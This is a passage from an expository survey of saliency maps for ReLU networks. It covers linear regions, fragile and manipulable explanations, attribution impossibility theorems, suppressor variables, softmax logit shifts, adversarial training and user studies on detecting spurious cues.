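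In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) offer part of an explanation. They define local complexity as the density of region boundaries around the data, averaged over small random shifts of the network's biases. A unit adds to this density if its weighted sum is often close to zero, changes quickly with the input, and can still affect the output through open gates. They show that the density is lower when the hidden layers represent the data in fewer dimensions. They also bound it by a measure of how large the network's weights need to be, so training that favours small weights should also favour fewer boundaries near the data. These bounds make the last phase plausible, but they don't explain why it comes so late.

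If the boundaries do gather this way, then late in training the linear map of a confidently classified image holds over a wider range, while the map of a borderline image holds over a narrower one. That is unfortunate, because borderline predictions are often the ones people most want explained.

The improvement may also be absent from many standard classifiers. Humayun and colleagues show mathematically that batch normalisation, which most modern image classifiers use, pulls the boundaries towards the training data. In their experiments, it weakened the last phase. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising and the boundaries showed no sign of moving away from the training data.

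### Predictions made through the gates alone

An input can also affect the prediction without any of its features having a non-zero weight. Consider a single neuron of a gated linear network with two features and the usual constant input, whose logit we set to 1. The gate checks whether the first feature is at least 0.5. On both sides of this boundary the weights on the two features are zero, but the weight on the constant is 2 on one side and −2 on the other:

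| First feature | Weights on the features | Weight on the constant | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |

The prediction depends entirely on the first feature, yet the saliency map is blank and the contributions are zero for every input. Even integrated gradients are zero, because they add up slopes along a path and the output changes only by a jump. They therefore violate completeness, which assumes an output without jumps.

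A ReLU network's output is continuous, but its map can also be blank. In the saturation example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the map is blank at x = 2 because the whole output comes from the bias term.

These examples are extreme, but trained networks can work in a similar way. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar's accurate version of VGG-16, in which the photograph acts only through the gates, would have a blank map for every photograph. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) likewise concludes from experiments that the gates of a ReLU network hold almost all the information it learns. This conclusion is about accuracy, so we can't use it to judge how badly the linear map predicts the effect of a given change.

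Veness and colleagues define the gates in gated linear networks as functions of "side information", which can differ from the input that the weights multiply. This makes it easy to test how much the gates matter. Their digit classifier uses the same image for both, but researchers could give the gates an image of a 3 and the weights an image of an 8. If the prediction matched the gates' image, the map would leave out most of what decides the class.

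A saliency map could also come with a description of the gates. This is awkward in ordinary ReLU networks, because the boundary of a deep unit bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier one. The boundaries in a deep linearly gated network don't bend. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that each path through such a network is active on an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden layer. A gated linear network has equally simple gates. Each of the ten networks in the digit classifier has 76 neurons with four boundaries each, so a program could list an image's distance from all 304 boundaries in a network and the prediction on the other side of each. But the boundaries have random directions, so a person reading the list would see which changes matter but might not be able to name them.

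### Why nearly identical inputs can have different maps

If the weights change quickly between nearby inputs, two inputs that look the same can have very different maps. For example, the points (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) lie on opposite sides of a boundary of the two-gate ReLU network. They are 0.014 apart and their outputs are almost equal, at 1.99 and 2.02, but the effective weights are (−1, 5) at the first point and (2, 2) at the second.

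*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) demonstrated this for image classifiers by searching for small changes that alter the map but not the predicted class. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it also compared the direction in which the importance scores change fastest with the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. The two were roughly at right angles, so it is possible to change the map while barely changing the prediction. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made the map look like a picture of their choice. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph turned its map into the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

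Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the geometry of the network and derive an upper limit on how much a map can change. The gradient is always perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant. Moving an input along this surface leaves the output the same and turns the gradient only where the surface is curved. If the curvature is strong, even a short move turns the gradient and so changes the map.

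The simplest case is a network with one unit, f(x) = H(w·x), for which Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the limit

change in the gradient ≤ (largest curvature of H) · ‖w‖² · (change in the input)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For a smooth version of a ReLU whose slope rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, the curvature is about 100. A true ReLU bends at a single point, so its curvature there is infinite and the limit is no help. This agrees with the example above, where the map changes completely however close together the two points are.

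A gradient can be unstable and still be correct. Both maps in the example correctly predict the effect of very small changes at their own points. The instability shows that neither map predicts the effect of larger changes, the same limitation that arises when the boundary is close. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* also attributes the problem mainly to the network and does not conclude that saliency maps are meaningless.

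Bhusal and colleagues therefore tried to make the maps steadier by changing the training. They started with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to mislead it. This made the maps sparser, and more stable when they added random noise to the image. But it also made the maps change more relative to changes in the logits. To reduce this side effect, they inserted a step near the start of the network that blurs the internal activations and adds the result to the original activations.

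They measured the side effect by relative output stability, for which lower numbers are better, on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, instability of gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
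| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, instability of gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, instability of gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring recovered some of the lost stability, but by this measure the ordinary networks still had the steadiest gradients on all three datasets. The same was true of integrated gradients. Accuracy also fell sharply, by nearly 30 percentage points on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues report that the new maps rank pixels as faithfully as before according to ROAD. This is weak support, because Song, Cha and Seo found that blurring a finished map usually improves its ROAD score.

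### What complete attributions can reveal about a model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients do not, in general, predict the effect of larger changes better than the gradient does, even though they take account of the whole path from the baseline to the input. They also prove that integrated gradients can be uninformative even about small changes.

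Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of a map as a hypothesis test. A user sees the score of one feature and wants to know whether raising the feature, within some distance δ of its current value, would raise the output (the first hypothesis) or lower it (the second). They judge the user's rule for turning the score into an answer by two probabilities. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are calculated for the worst case among all models that fit the hypothesis. If the user has no information about the model, the two always add up to 1. For example, ignoring the map and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, while always rejecting the first hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

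The theorem applies to attribution methods that satisfy two axioms. The first is completeness, where the baseline may now be a set of inputs whose outputs are averaged. The second is linearity, which has nothing to do with whether the network is linear. It requires that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, then every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. For every such method and every rule, the theorem states that

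specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Compare these two models:

A(x) = x/2

B(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the score must be 1 for both by completeness. But near x = 2, raising x by 0.1 raises A's output by 0.05 and lowers B's by 0.1. The score depends only on the outputs at the two end points, and a flexible model's output can vary in any way between them. The argument extends to models with many features by linearity.

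A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that used SHAP to decide which patient eligibility criteria could be dropped from cancer trials. Its researchers took a score near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. The theorem shows that the scores alone could not establish this conclusion, although it may still be true.

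A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out better behavior in real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this partly by averaging over a family of very simple models, a·xⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is random. At x = 1 and with a suitable baseline, any complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope in at least a quarter of the models.

Second, they ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, then tested whether the attribution showed which direction raises the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

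The result for images counts against maps of effective weights, which equal the gradient in a ReLU network. Short distances to the boundary may be part of the cause. A change of 10% of the range is about 25 grey levels, while in the ordinary MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, changing the right pixel by less than two levels was typically enough to reach a boundary. However, Bilodeau and colleagues tested single pixels, which have little effect on the output by themselves, so their results don't settle whether a map can predict the effect of changing a whole object.

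### Where the theorem does not apply

Bilodeau and colleagues make an exception when the change δ is small enough for a rule based on the gradient to determine with certainty whether a model is sensitive to a feature. In the one-feature example, the gradients at x = 2 are 0.5 for A and −1 for B, which distinguishes the two models. SHAP and integrated gradients can still fail for such small changes, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves near the baseline.

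The theorem also does not cover gradient times input in a network with bias terms, because the contributions do not add up to the required difference. The user can recover the gradient for any nonzero feature by dividing the feature's contribution by its value. Completeness, which researchers often treat as a virtue, is part of the reason integrated gradients hide the local behaviour.

Networks without bias terms seem to be an exception to the theorem. Integrated gradients satisfy both axioms for these networks, yet with a baseline of zero they equal gradient times input, so the scores reveal how the output responds to small changes. This is not a contradiction because of the theorem's main assumption, that the family of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour the user might ask about, the family must contain every model that behaves that way near the feature's current value and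 consists of any two linear pieces elsewhere.

Ordinary ReLU networks satisfy this assumption if they are large enough, but bias-free ones do not. Suppose the output is 1 whenever the feature is close to its current value. Making the whole input 1% larger keeps the feature close to that value, so the output should stay at 1, but a bias-free network's output scales with its input and rises to 1.01. Bias-free networks therefore do not include even the simplest model that is insensitive to the feature. They also cannot behave like B, which changes direction between the baseline and the input. This exception is an inference from the identity for bias-free networks and the assumption, and Bilodeau and colleagues do not prove it.

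It is also a narrow exception. The scores give no information about features whose value is zero, and they still don't predict the effect of large changes in the input. For example, without the −1, the two-gate network outputs 3 at (2, 1), with scores of −2 and 5. The linear model −x1 + 5·x2 has the same output and scores there, but setting x1 to zero raises its output to 5 and lowers the network's to 2.

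### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the question precisely and answering it by running the model on changed inputs. If the question is what happens when x1 becomes zero, one run is enough. To find out whether any change within a range has an effect, the user can try random values, and their formula gives the number of runs required. Suppose the output changes no faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of at least 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Five random runs then detect it with a probability of 92%, with no risk of a false alarm.

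Testing several features at once is much harder. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to answer the same question correctly with a probability of over 90%. In the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can test every possible change to a photograph this way. A map can still help people choose which changes to try first.

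## Whether a large weight means the model relies on that feature

A model can rely on a feature that is not real evidence for the answer. This can happen even in a linear model, whose weights are exact for every input. People often take a high score in a saliency map to mean both that the model relies on the feature and that the feature is real evidence.

### Features that cancel noise

In the earlier example, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the signal and d is background noise. The best predictor of s is x1 − x2, which gives x2 as large a weight as x1 even though x2 alone contains no information about s.

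Stefan Haufe and others described the problem in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) returns to it and calls features like x2 suppressor variables. A suppressor is statistically independent of the target but related to an informative feature. In the paper's medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need to give age a weight to correct for this.

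A suppressor can even get the largest weight. Suppose that only x1 depends on the target and that both features contain noise, with standard deviations n1 and n2 and a correlation of c. The weights of the best linear classifier then have the ratio

w2/w1 = −c·n1/n2

If the correlation is 0.9 and the noise in x1 is ten times as strong as in x2, the weight on x2 is nine times as large as the weight on x1.

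Nonlinear models have the same problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where the label is the sign of s1·s2. The best classifier takes the sign of (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), and the gradient of this product is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). For s1 = 2 and s2 = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3). The suppressor x3 has the largest weight in absolute value, as it does for every example in the negative class, because s1 and s2 have opposite signs there.

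Haufe and colleagues list the methods known to give suppressors non-zero scores, including the gradient, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) confirmed on artificial data that many popular methods do poorly when suppressors are present. Other benchmarks may miss the problem. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that many of them avoid realistic correlations between an object and its background, which create suppressors in images.

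### Patterns instead of weights

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a model's filter from its pattern. The filter is the weight vector, which extracts the signal from the input. The pattern is the direction in which the input changes when the signal changes. In the example with x1 = s + d and x2 = d, the filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0), because raising s raises x1 and doesn't change x2.

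The noise largely determines the filter. If x2 contained the noise at half strength, the filter would have to be (1, −2), while the pattern would still be (1, 0). Nobody can therefore work out the pattern from the weights alone. It has to come from data:

pattern = cov(x, y) / var(y)

Here y is the model's output. In the example y equals s, which varies with x1 but not with x2, so the formula gives (1, 0). Neuroscientists still use this kind of correction. For instance, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from brain connections.

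PatternNet extends the idea to ReLU networks by estimating a pattern for every unit from training images. A unit's weights have to cancel noise only when its gate is open, so the method estimates the pattern from the inputs that open the gate. It then runs the usual backward pass with patterns in place of weights to produce a picture of the signal. PatternAttribution instead multiplies each weight by its pattern entry and produces a score for each pixel.

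Kindermans and colleagues tested both ideas on VGG-16. They first removed the estimated signal from each unit's input and measured how well the remainder predicted the unit's output. Removing the direction of the weight vector worked to some extent in the first layer, but in higher layers it worked little better than removing a random direction. The patterns did better in every layer, partly because the method optimizes them for this measure.

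In the other, more independent test, they replaced patches of the image with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. That probability fell fastest, by a large margin, when the patches were scored with PatternAttribution. However, patterns that ignored whether gates were open or shut did worse than the plain weights, so the correction needs to account for the gates.

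Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternNet has shown weaknesses on nonlinear benchmarks with suppressors. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one input and measures how each feature varies with that model's output among nearby training examples. In the three-feature example, it gave x3 a score of almost zero. It also produced fewer false positives than other methods on images of simple shapes against noisy backgrounds. The neighbourhood must be fairly wide, because features are hardly correlated within a very small, round neighbourhood and the method then returns something close to the original weights.

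### True of the model or true of the data

One reply is that the model does use x2. If s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are (3, 2) and the output is 1. Setting x2 to zero raises the output to 3, as the weight implies. On this view, the weight correctly describes the model, and the mistake is to read it as a fact about the data.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends attributions of this kind, called interventional, which measure how the output changes when someone changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. Conditional attributions measure how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the two can differ widely when features are correlated, and critics of interventional attributions object that they test the model on inputs that never occur.

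The example shows how far apart the answers can be. Assume that s and d are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance:

| Score at (3, 2) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution, or interventional SHAP with a baseline of zero | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Weight times pattern times output | 1 | 0 |

To get the conditional SHAP scores, we average each feature's effect on the expected output over the two orders of learning the features. Learning x1 = 3 first raises the expected output from 0 to 1.5, and learning x2 then lowers it to 1. Learning x2 first leaves it at 0, and learning x1 then raises it to 1. Conditional SHAP therefore shrinks the suppressor's score, but not to zero.

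*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that neither kind is better in general, and finds that one works better for credit risk modelling and the other for biological discovery. This seems right, because a bank that wants to know how its model would treat a changed application needs to know about the model, whereas a biologist looking for genes related to a disease needs to know about the data.

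Haufe and colleagues raise the harder objection that "using a feature" is ambiguous. If the noise d changes in the world, x1 and x2 change together and the output stays the same. So the model needs x2 to calculate its output, but that output is independent of x2. The linear map predicts both results correctly, since equal changes in x1 and x2 cancel. Viewers of a saliency map miss this because they read each score separately.

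This ambiguity matters when people use saliency maps to judge models. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The weight alone does not show whether the model is exploiting the attribute or removing the attribute's effect from other features so that the attribute does not influence the prediction.

Watermarks pose the same problem. *Feature salience* (2026) trained image classifiers on data in which a watermark was equally common in every class, so that it could at most be a suppressor. These classifiers did equally well on images without watermarks. The paper concludes that rejecting or "correcting" such a model would be unnecessary and might lower its performance. A map that highlights a watermark is therefore a reason to investigate, which has to include checking how the watermark relates to the classes.

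Tests that remove features cannot settle this either. Removing x2 makes the model's predictions worse, so a method that scores x2 highly correctly passes as faithful to the model. But whether the model predicts well "for the right reasons" also depends on the data.

### How softmax separates the logits from the decision

With more than one class there is a further problem, because the map usually explains the logit of a single class, while the decision depends on how the logits compare. Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with softmax:

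probability of class A = exp(logit of A) / (sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every logit, and g can be any function.

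Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes, whose logits are A = 2·x1 and B = x2. We can add g = 5·x2 to both:

| At (1, 1) | Logits A, B | Gradient of A | Gradient of B | Gradient of A − B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.73 |
| With g added | 7, 6 | (2, 5) | (0, 6) | (2, −1) | 0.73 |

The two classifiers give the same probabilities for every input. The first classifier's map for class A leaves x2 blank, while in the second's, x2 appears to be the strongest evidence for A. Both maps misrepresent the decision, because raising x2 makes A less probable.

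Taking the difference between the two logits avoids the problem because g cancels. The gradient of this difference, (2, −1), correctly shows that x1 favours A and x2 favours B. With more classes, the same subtraction explains why the network prefers one class to another. Subtracting the average over all classes also works, and this step made the object reappear in the B-cos maps that had highlighted the image's edges.

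The gradient of the probability is also unaffected, but McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, note that it is close to zero when the network is very confident. They reduce the confidence by dividing all the logits by a constant, which they choose using separate validation data.

Lerma and Lucas (2023) carried out the trick on VGG-19 in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps made from the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Maps made from the probabilities did not change.

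This can matter even in a network that nobody has tampered with, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not penalize such a shared function. However, the examples do not show how large the shared part is in ordinary networks, and a gradient that includes it is still the correct gradient of the logit.

If a network instead has a separate sigmoid for each class, each probability depends on only one logit, so adding g changes it. In the example, the probability of A would rise from σ(2) = 0.88 to σ(7) = 0.999. The digit classifier of Veness and colleagues works this way, so each of its maps corresponds to a specific probability. But if the classifier picks the digit with the highest probability, adding g still doesn't change its choice. To explain why it chose 3 rather than 8, we have to compare the maps for the two digits.

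### The density hypothesis

The gradient of a logit often resembles the object in the photograph, which is puzzling if the gradient can look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation based on a second interpretation of the logits, in which exp(logit of class i) is an unnormalized estimate of how common an image is among the images of class i. If all classes are equally common, applying Bayes' rule to these estimates gives exactly the softmax probabilities.

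On this reading, every classifier contains an implicit model of what each class looks like, and the gradient of a logit points in the direction that makes the image more typical of the class. Adding g changes the implicit model but not the classifier. The hypothesis is that gradient maps look meaningful when the implicit model happens to be close to the real distribution of images.

To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. One had ordinary training. In the second, an extra term in the loss, called score matching, brought the implicit model closer to the data. In the third, the opposite term pushed it away. The fourth had a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by repeatedly changing random inputs to raise a class's logit, and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class:

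| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The quality of the maps followed a similar order. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the lowest scores, accuracy fell least for the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty, and most for the network with the opposite term.

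These networks might have coped better with altered images, so Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs. The gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This result counts against treating the gradient as a description of one particular model.

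The experiments support the hypothesis but do not isolate the cause. The gradient penalty does not target the distribution of images, yet it produced more recognisable images than score matching, so smoothness may explain much of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret also do not explain why ordinary training should bring the implicit model close to the data. They advise practitioners to avoid gradients of logits or, if they must use them, to do so only with networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty.

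### Whether large gradients mark useful pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind gradient maps directly. The assumption is that pixels with larger gradients, ignoring the sign, matter more for the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, adapts the remove-and-retrain benchmark. They rank each image's pixels by gradient and make two new datasets. One keeps only the top k% of the pixels and the other only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. They train a new network on each and subtract:

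DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive result supports the assumption, and a random ranking gives zero on average. If the result is negative, the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues averaged over five runs and varied k from 5% upwards. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones:

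| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and considerably higher |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | No better than random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad groups of photographs) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |

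The gradients of ordinary networks ranked pixels worse than chance on the two datasets of photographs. Stronger adversarial training improved the results on all four datasets.

Comparing the top pixels with the bottom pixels is fairer than looking at the top ones alone, because both new networks get the same number. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the measure still assumes a new network learns the same features as the original. The arrangement of the pixels may also affect the result, since Song and colleagues found that scattered gaps do much less damage than one solid gap. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew the correct answer.

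### Leakage from other images

Each image in this dataset, BlockMNIST, has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

The networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly. Erasing the patch left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks did not rely on it. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the patch, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

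Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where useful features appear in other images. In a second dataset, where the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the top block, as this explanation predicts.

The gradient here correctly measures the network's sensitivity to the patch, since drawing part of a digit over it could well change the output. But the patch did not help determine the class, though someone looking at the map would conclude that it did. A large weight can thus mean that the network would respond to a feature if it were there.

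A theorem shows that leakage can occur even in a simple network. In the simplest case, an input has ten features, all zero except one chosen at random from the first five. That feature is 1 or −1 and gives the label. The sum of the first five features is enough to classify every input, and its gradient is 1 on all five, whichever one is nonzero.

Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinite width. If training converges, it produces a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes. At least one such classifier has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal could be and zero where it never is, even with a little noise in the features. They do not prove that every trained network ends up with this kind of gradient, but networks with 10,000 hidden units did in their experiments.

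The theorem is about weights. Contributions, which are the gradient multiplied by the input, locate the signal better in this example. If the input is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) followed by five zeros, only the third feature gets a nonzero score, because every position without the signal is zero. The patch in BlockMNIST is not blank, so multiplying by the input would not necessarily remove it from the map.

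### Why adversarial training helps

The ten-feature example also suggests why adversarially trained networks have better gradients. Suppose that an adversary can change each feature by up to 0.35. If the signal is 1, the adversary can lower all of the first five features and bring their sum down from 1 to −0.75, which reverses the classification. A network can protect itself by ignoring small values:

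f = Σ [ReLU(xi − 0.35) − ReLU(−xi − 0.35)], summed over the first five features

After the same attack, this network still outputs 0.30 and gets the label right. Its gates are shut for every feature near zero, so its gradient is non-zero only where the signal is. When Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of this size, its gradients also highlighted the signal. They consider it an open question why this works in larger networks.

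McClure and colleagues found a similar benefit with artificial brain scans. Each scan belonged to one of three classes, and each class had its own pattern of active regions, some of them shared with one or both of the other classes. Every model classified new scans perfectly, but the quality of the maps varied widely. Adversarial training improved the maps. On real scans from the Human Connectome Project, it improved them greatly without harming accuracy.

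Their first measure compares a map with the difference between the class's pattern and the average pattern, and that difference is a property of the data. A model can classify perfectly using only some of the active regions, and a map that accurately showed this would score lower. A classifier that simply compares each scan with the average training scan of each class scored best on this measure. Their result shows that adversarial training makes maps resemble the informative features in the data, but it is weaker evidence that the maps describe the model better. BlockMNIST provides better evidence because Shah and colleagues checked that the networks did not need the patch.

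Adversarial training can substantially reduce accuracy, as it did in the experiments of Bhusal and colleagues. It also produces a different network, whose maps cannot explain the predictions of an existing network trained in the ordinary way.

### Rankings of correlated features

When two features carry nearly the same information, training may produce a model that relies on either one. If x1 and x2 are almost identical and the target equals x1, the models f = x1 and f = x2 predict about equally well. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first model relies entirely on x1 and the second entirely on x2.

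Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance in a model. They consider three properties:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- A complete ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

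The theorem states that no ranking has all three properties if, for some pair of correlated features, training can produce two models whose attributions rank them in opposite orders. This is because a complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, which contradicts the attributions of one model. A computer has checked the proof in the language Lean.

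Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption about opposite orders from symmetry. Swapping the two features must leave the problem equally hard, and training must involve chance, must not always produce the same model, and must not favour either feature. If the two features are also the only ones in their correlated group, retraining reverses their order half the time. The theorem does not apply to uncorrelated features. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues also assume that training lets one feature in each correlated group dominate.

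In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, retraining the model changed the feature rankings in 68% of them. The paper recommends averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Interchangeable features tie in this average, so the ranking is no longer complete. The average also describes what such models tend to learn, so explaining one particular model's decision still requires that model's own attributions.

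The theorem therefore limits what a map can show about the task, because another equally accurate network may have a different map. It does not count against the map as a description of a single network. Caraker and colleagues deal with overall importance, but the same argument applies to a single input if retrained networks rank two of its pixels in opposite orders.

Gated linear networks avoid the problem when two features are identical. All the weights in a layer start out equal, and identical features always receive the same updates, so their weights stay equal whatever the random gates are. This is not guaranteed for features that are merely correlated. Equal weights can also mislead, because the copies share the weight. If a linear model splits a total weight of 1 equally between two copies of a feature, each copy gets 0.5, and a single feature with a weight of 0.7 ranks above both.

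## Whether saliency maps help people find wrong reasons

Veness and colleagues hoped that their maps would reassure practitioners that a model predicts well for the right reasons. That reassurance is useful only if a flawed model's maps would have caused concern. Suppose that one model in five relies on a wrong cue, and that people who look at the maps approve 90% of the sound models and 60% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 models, they approve 72 sound ones and 12 flawed ones, so 14% of the approved models are flawed, compared with 20% of all the models. If they approved 90% of both kinds, 20% of the approved models would be flawed, so the maps would reassure people without helping them screen out flawed models.

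To test whether saliency maps help people find wrong reasons, researchers need a model with a known flaw, usually one they planted. The people who judge the model must not know about the flaw, and some of them must judge it without maps, because the predictions alone may reveal the flaw. The test also needs sound models, because otherwise participants who distrust every model would seem good at finding flaws.

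### Rating a dog classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) first tested the maps without users. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs on images with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

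Adebayo and colleagues drew maps with 15 methods and used SSIM to compare each map with two references. The first reference gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The second weights the first by the method's map of the background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second reference, and they conclude that the maps can identify this flaw. But VarGrad, which had the highest score on the second reference, scored only 0.075 on the first, so its success depends on the choice of reference. The gradient scored fairly well on both, with 0.62 and 0.83.

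The maps were less useful for finding training images with wrong labels. When a network had learned an image with the wrong label, its map for that image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the correct label.

For the user study, 54 people played the part of a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

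| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because of its predictions. They also relied on predictions when rejecting a model whose top layer had random weights and a model they saw classifying unfamiliar breeds.

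The maps seem to have mattered more for the model that relied on the background. Most participants said that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, and with two of the three methods its median rating was two points below that of the sound model. However, the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the model. The maps partly succeeded here, but it is hard to judge how much they helped because all the reported ratings come from people who saw maps. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people might rely less on the predictions in a field they know less well than dogs.

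### Cues that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a group without explanations and varied what participants knew. They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. In one flawed model, the hospital tag indicated that a child had not reached puberty.

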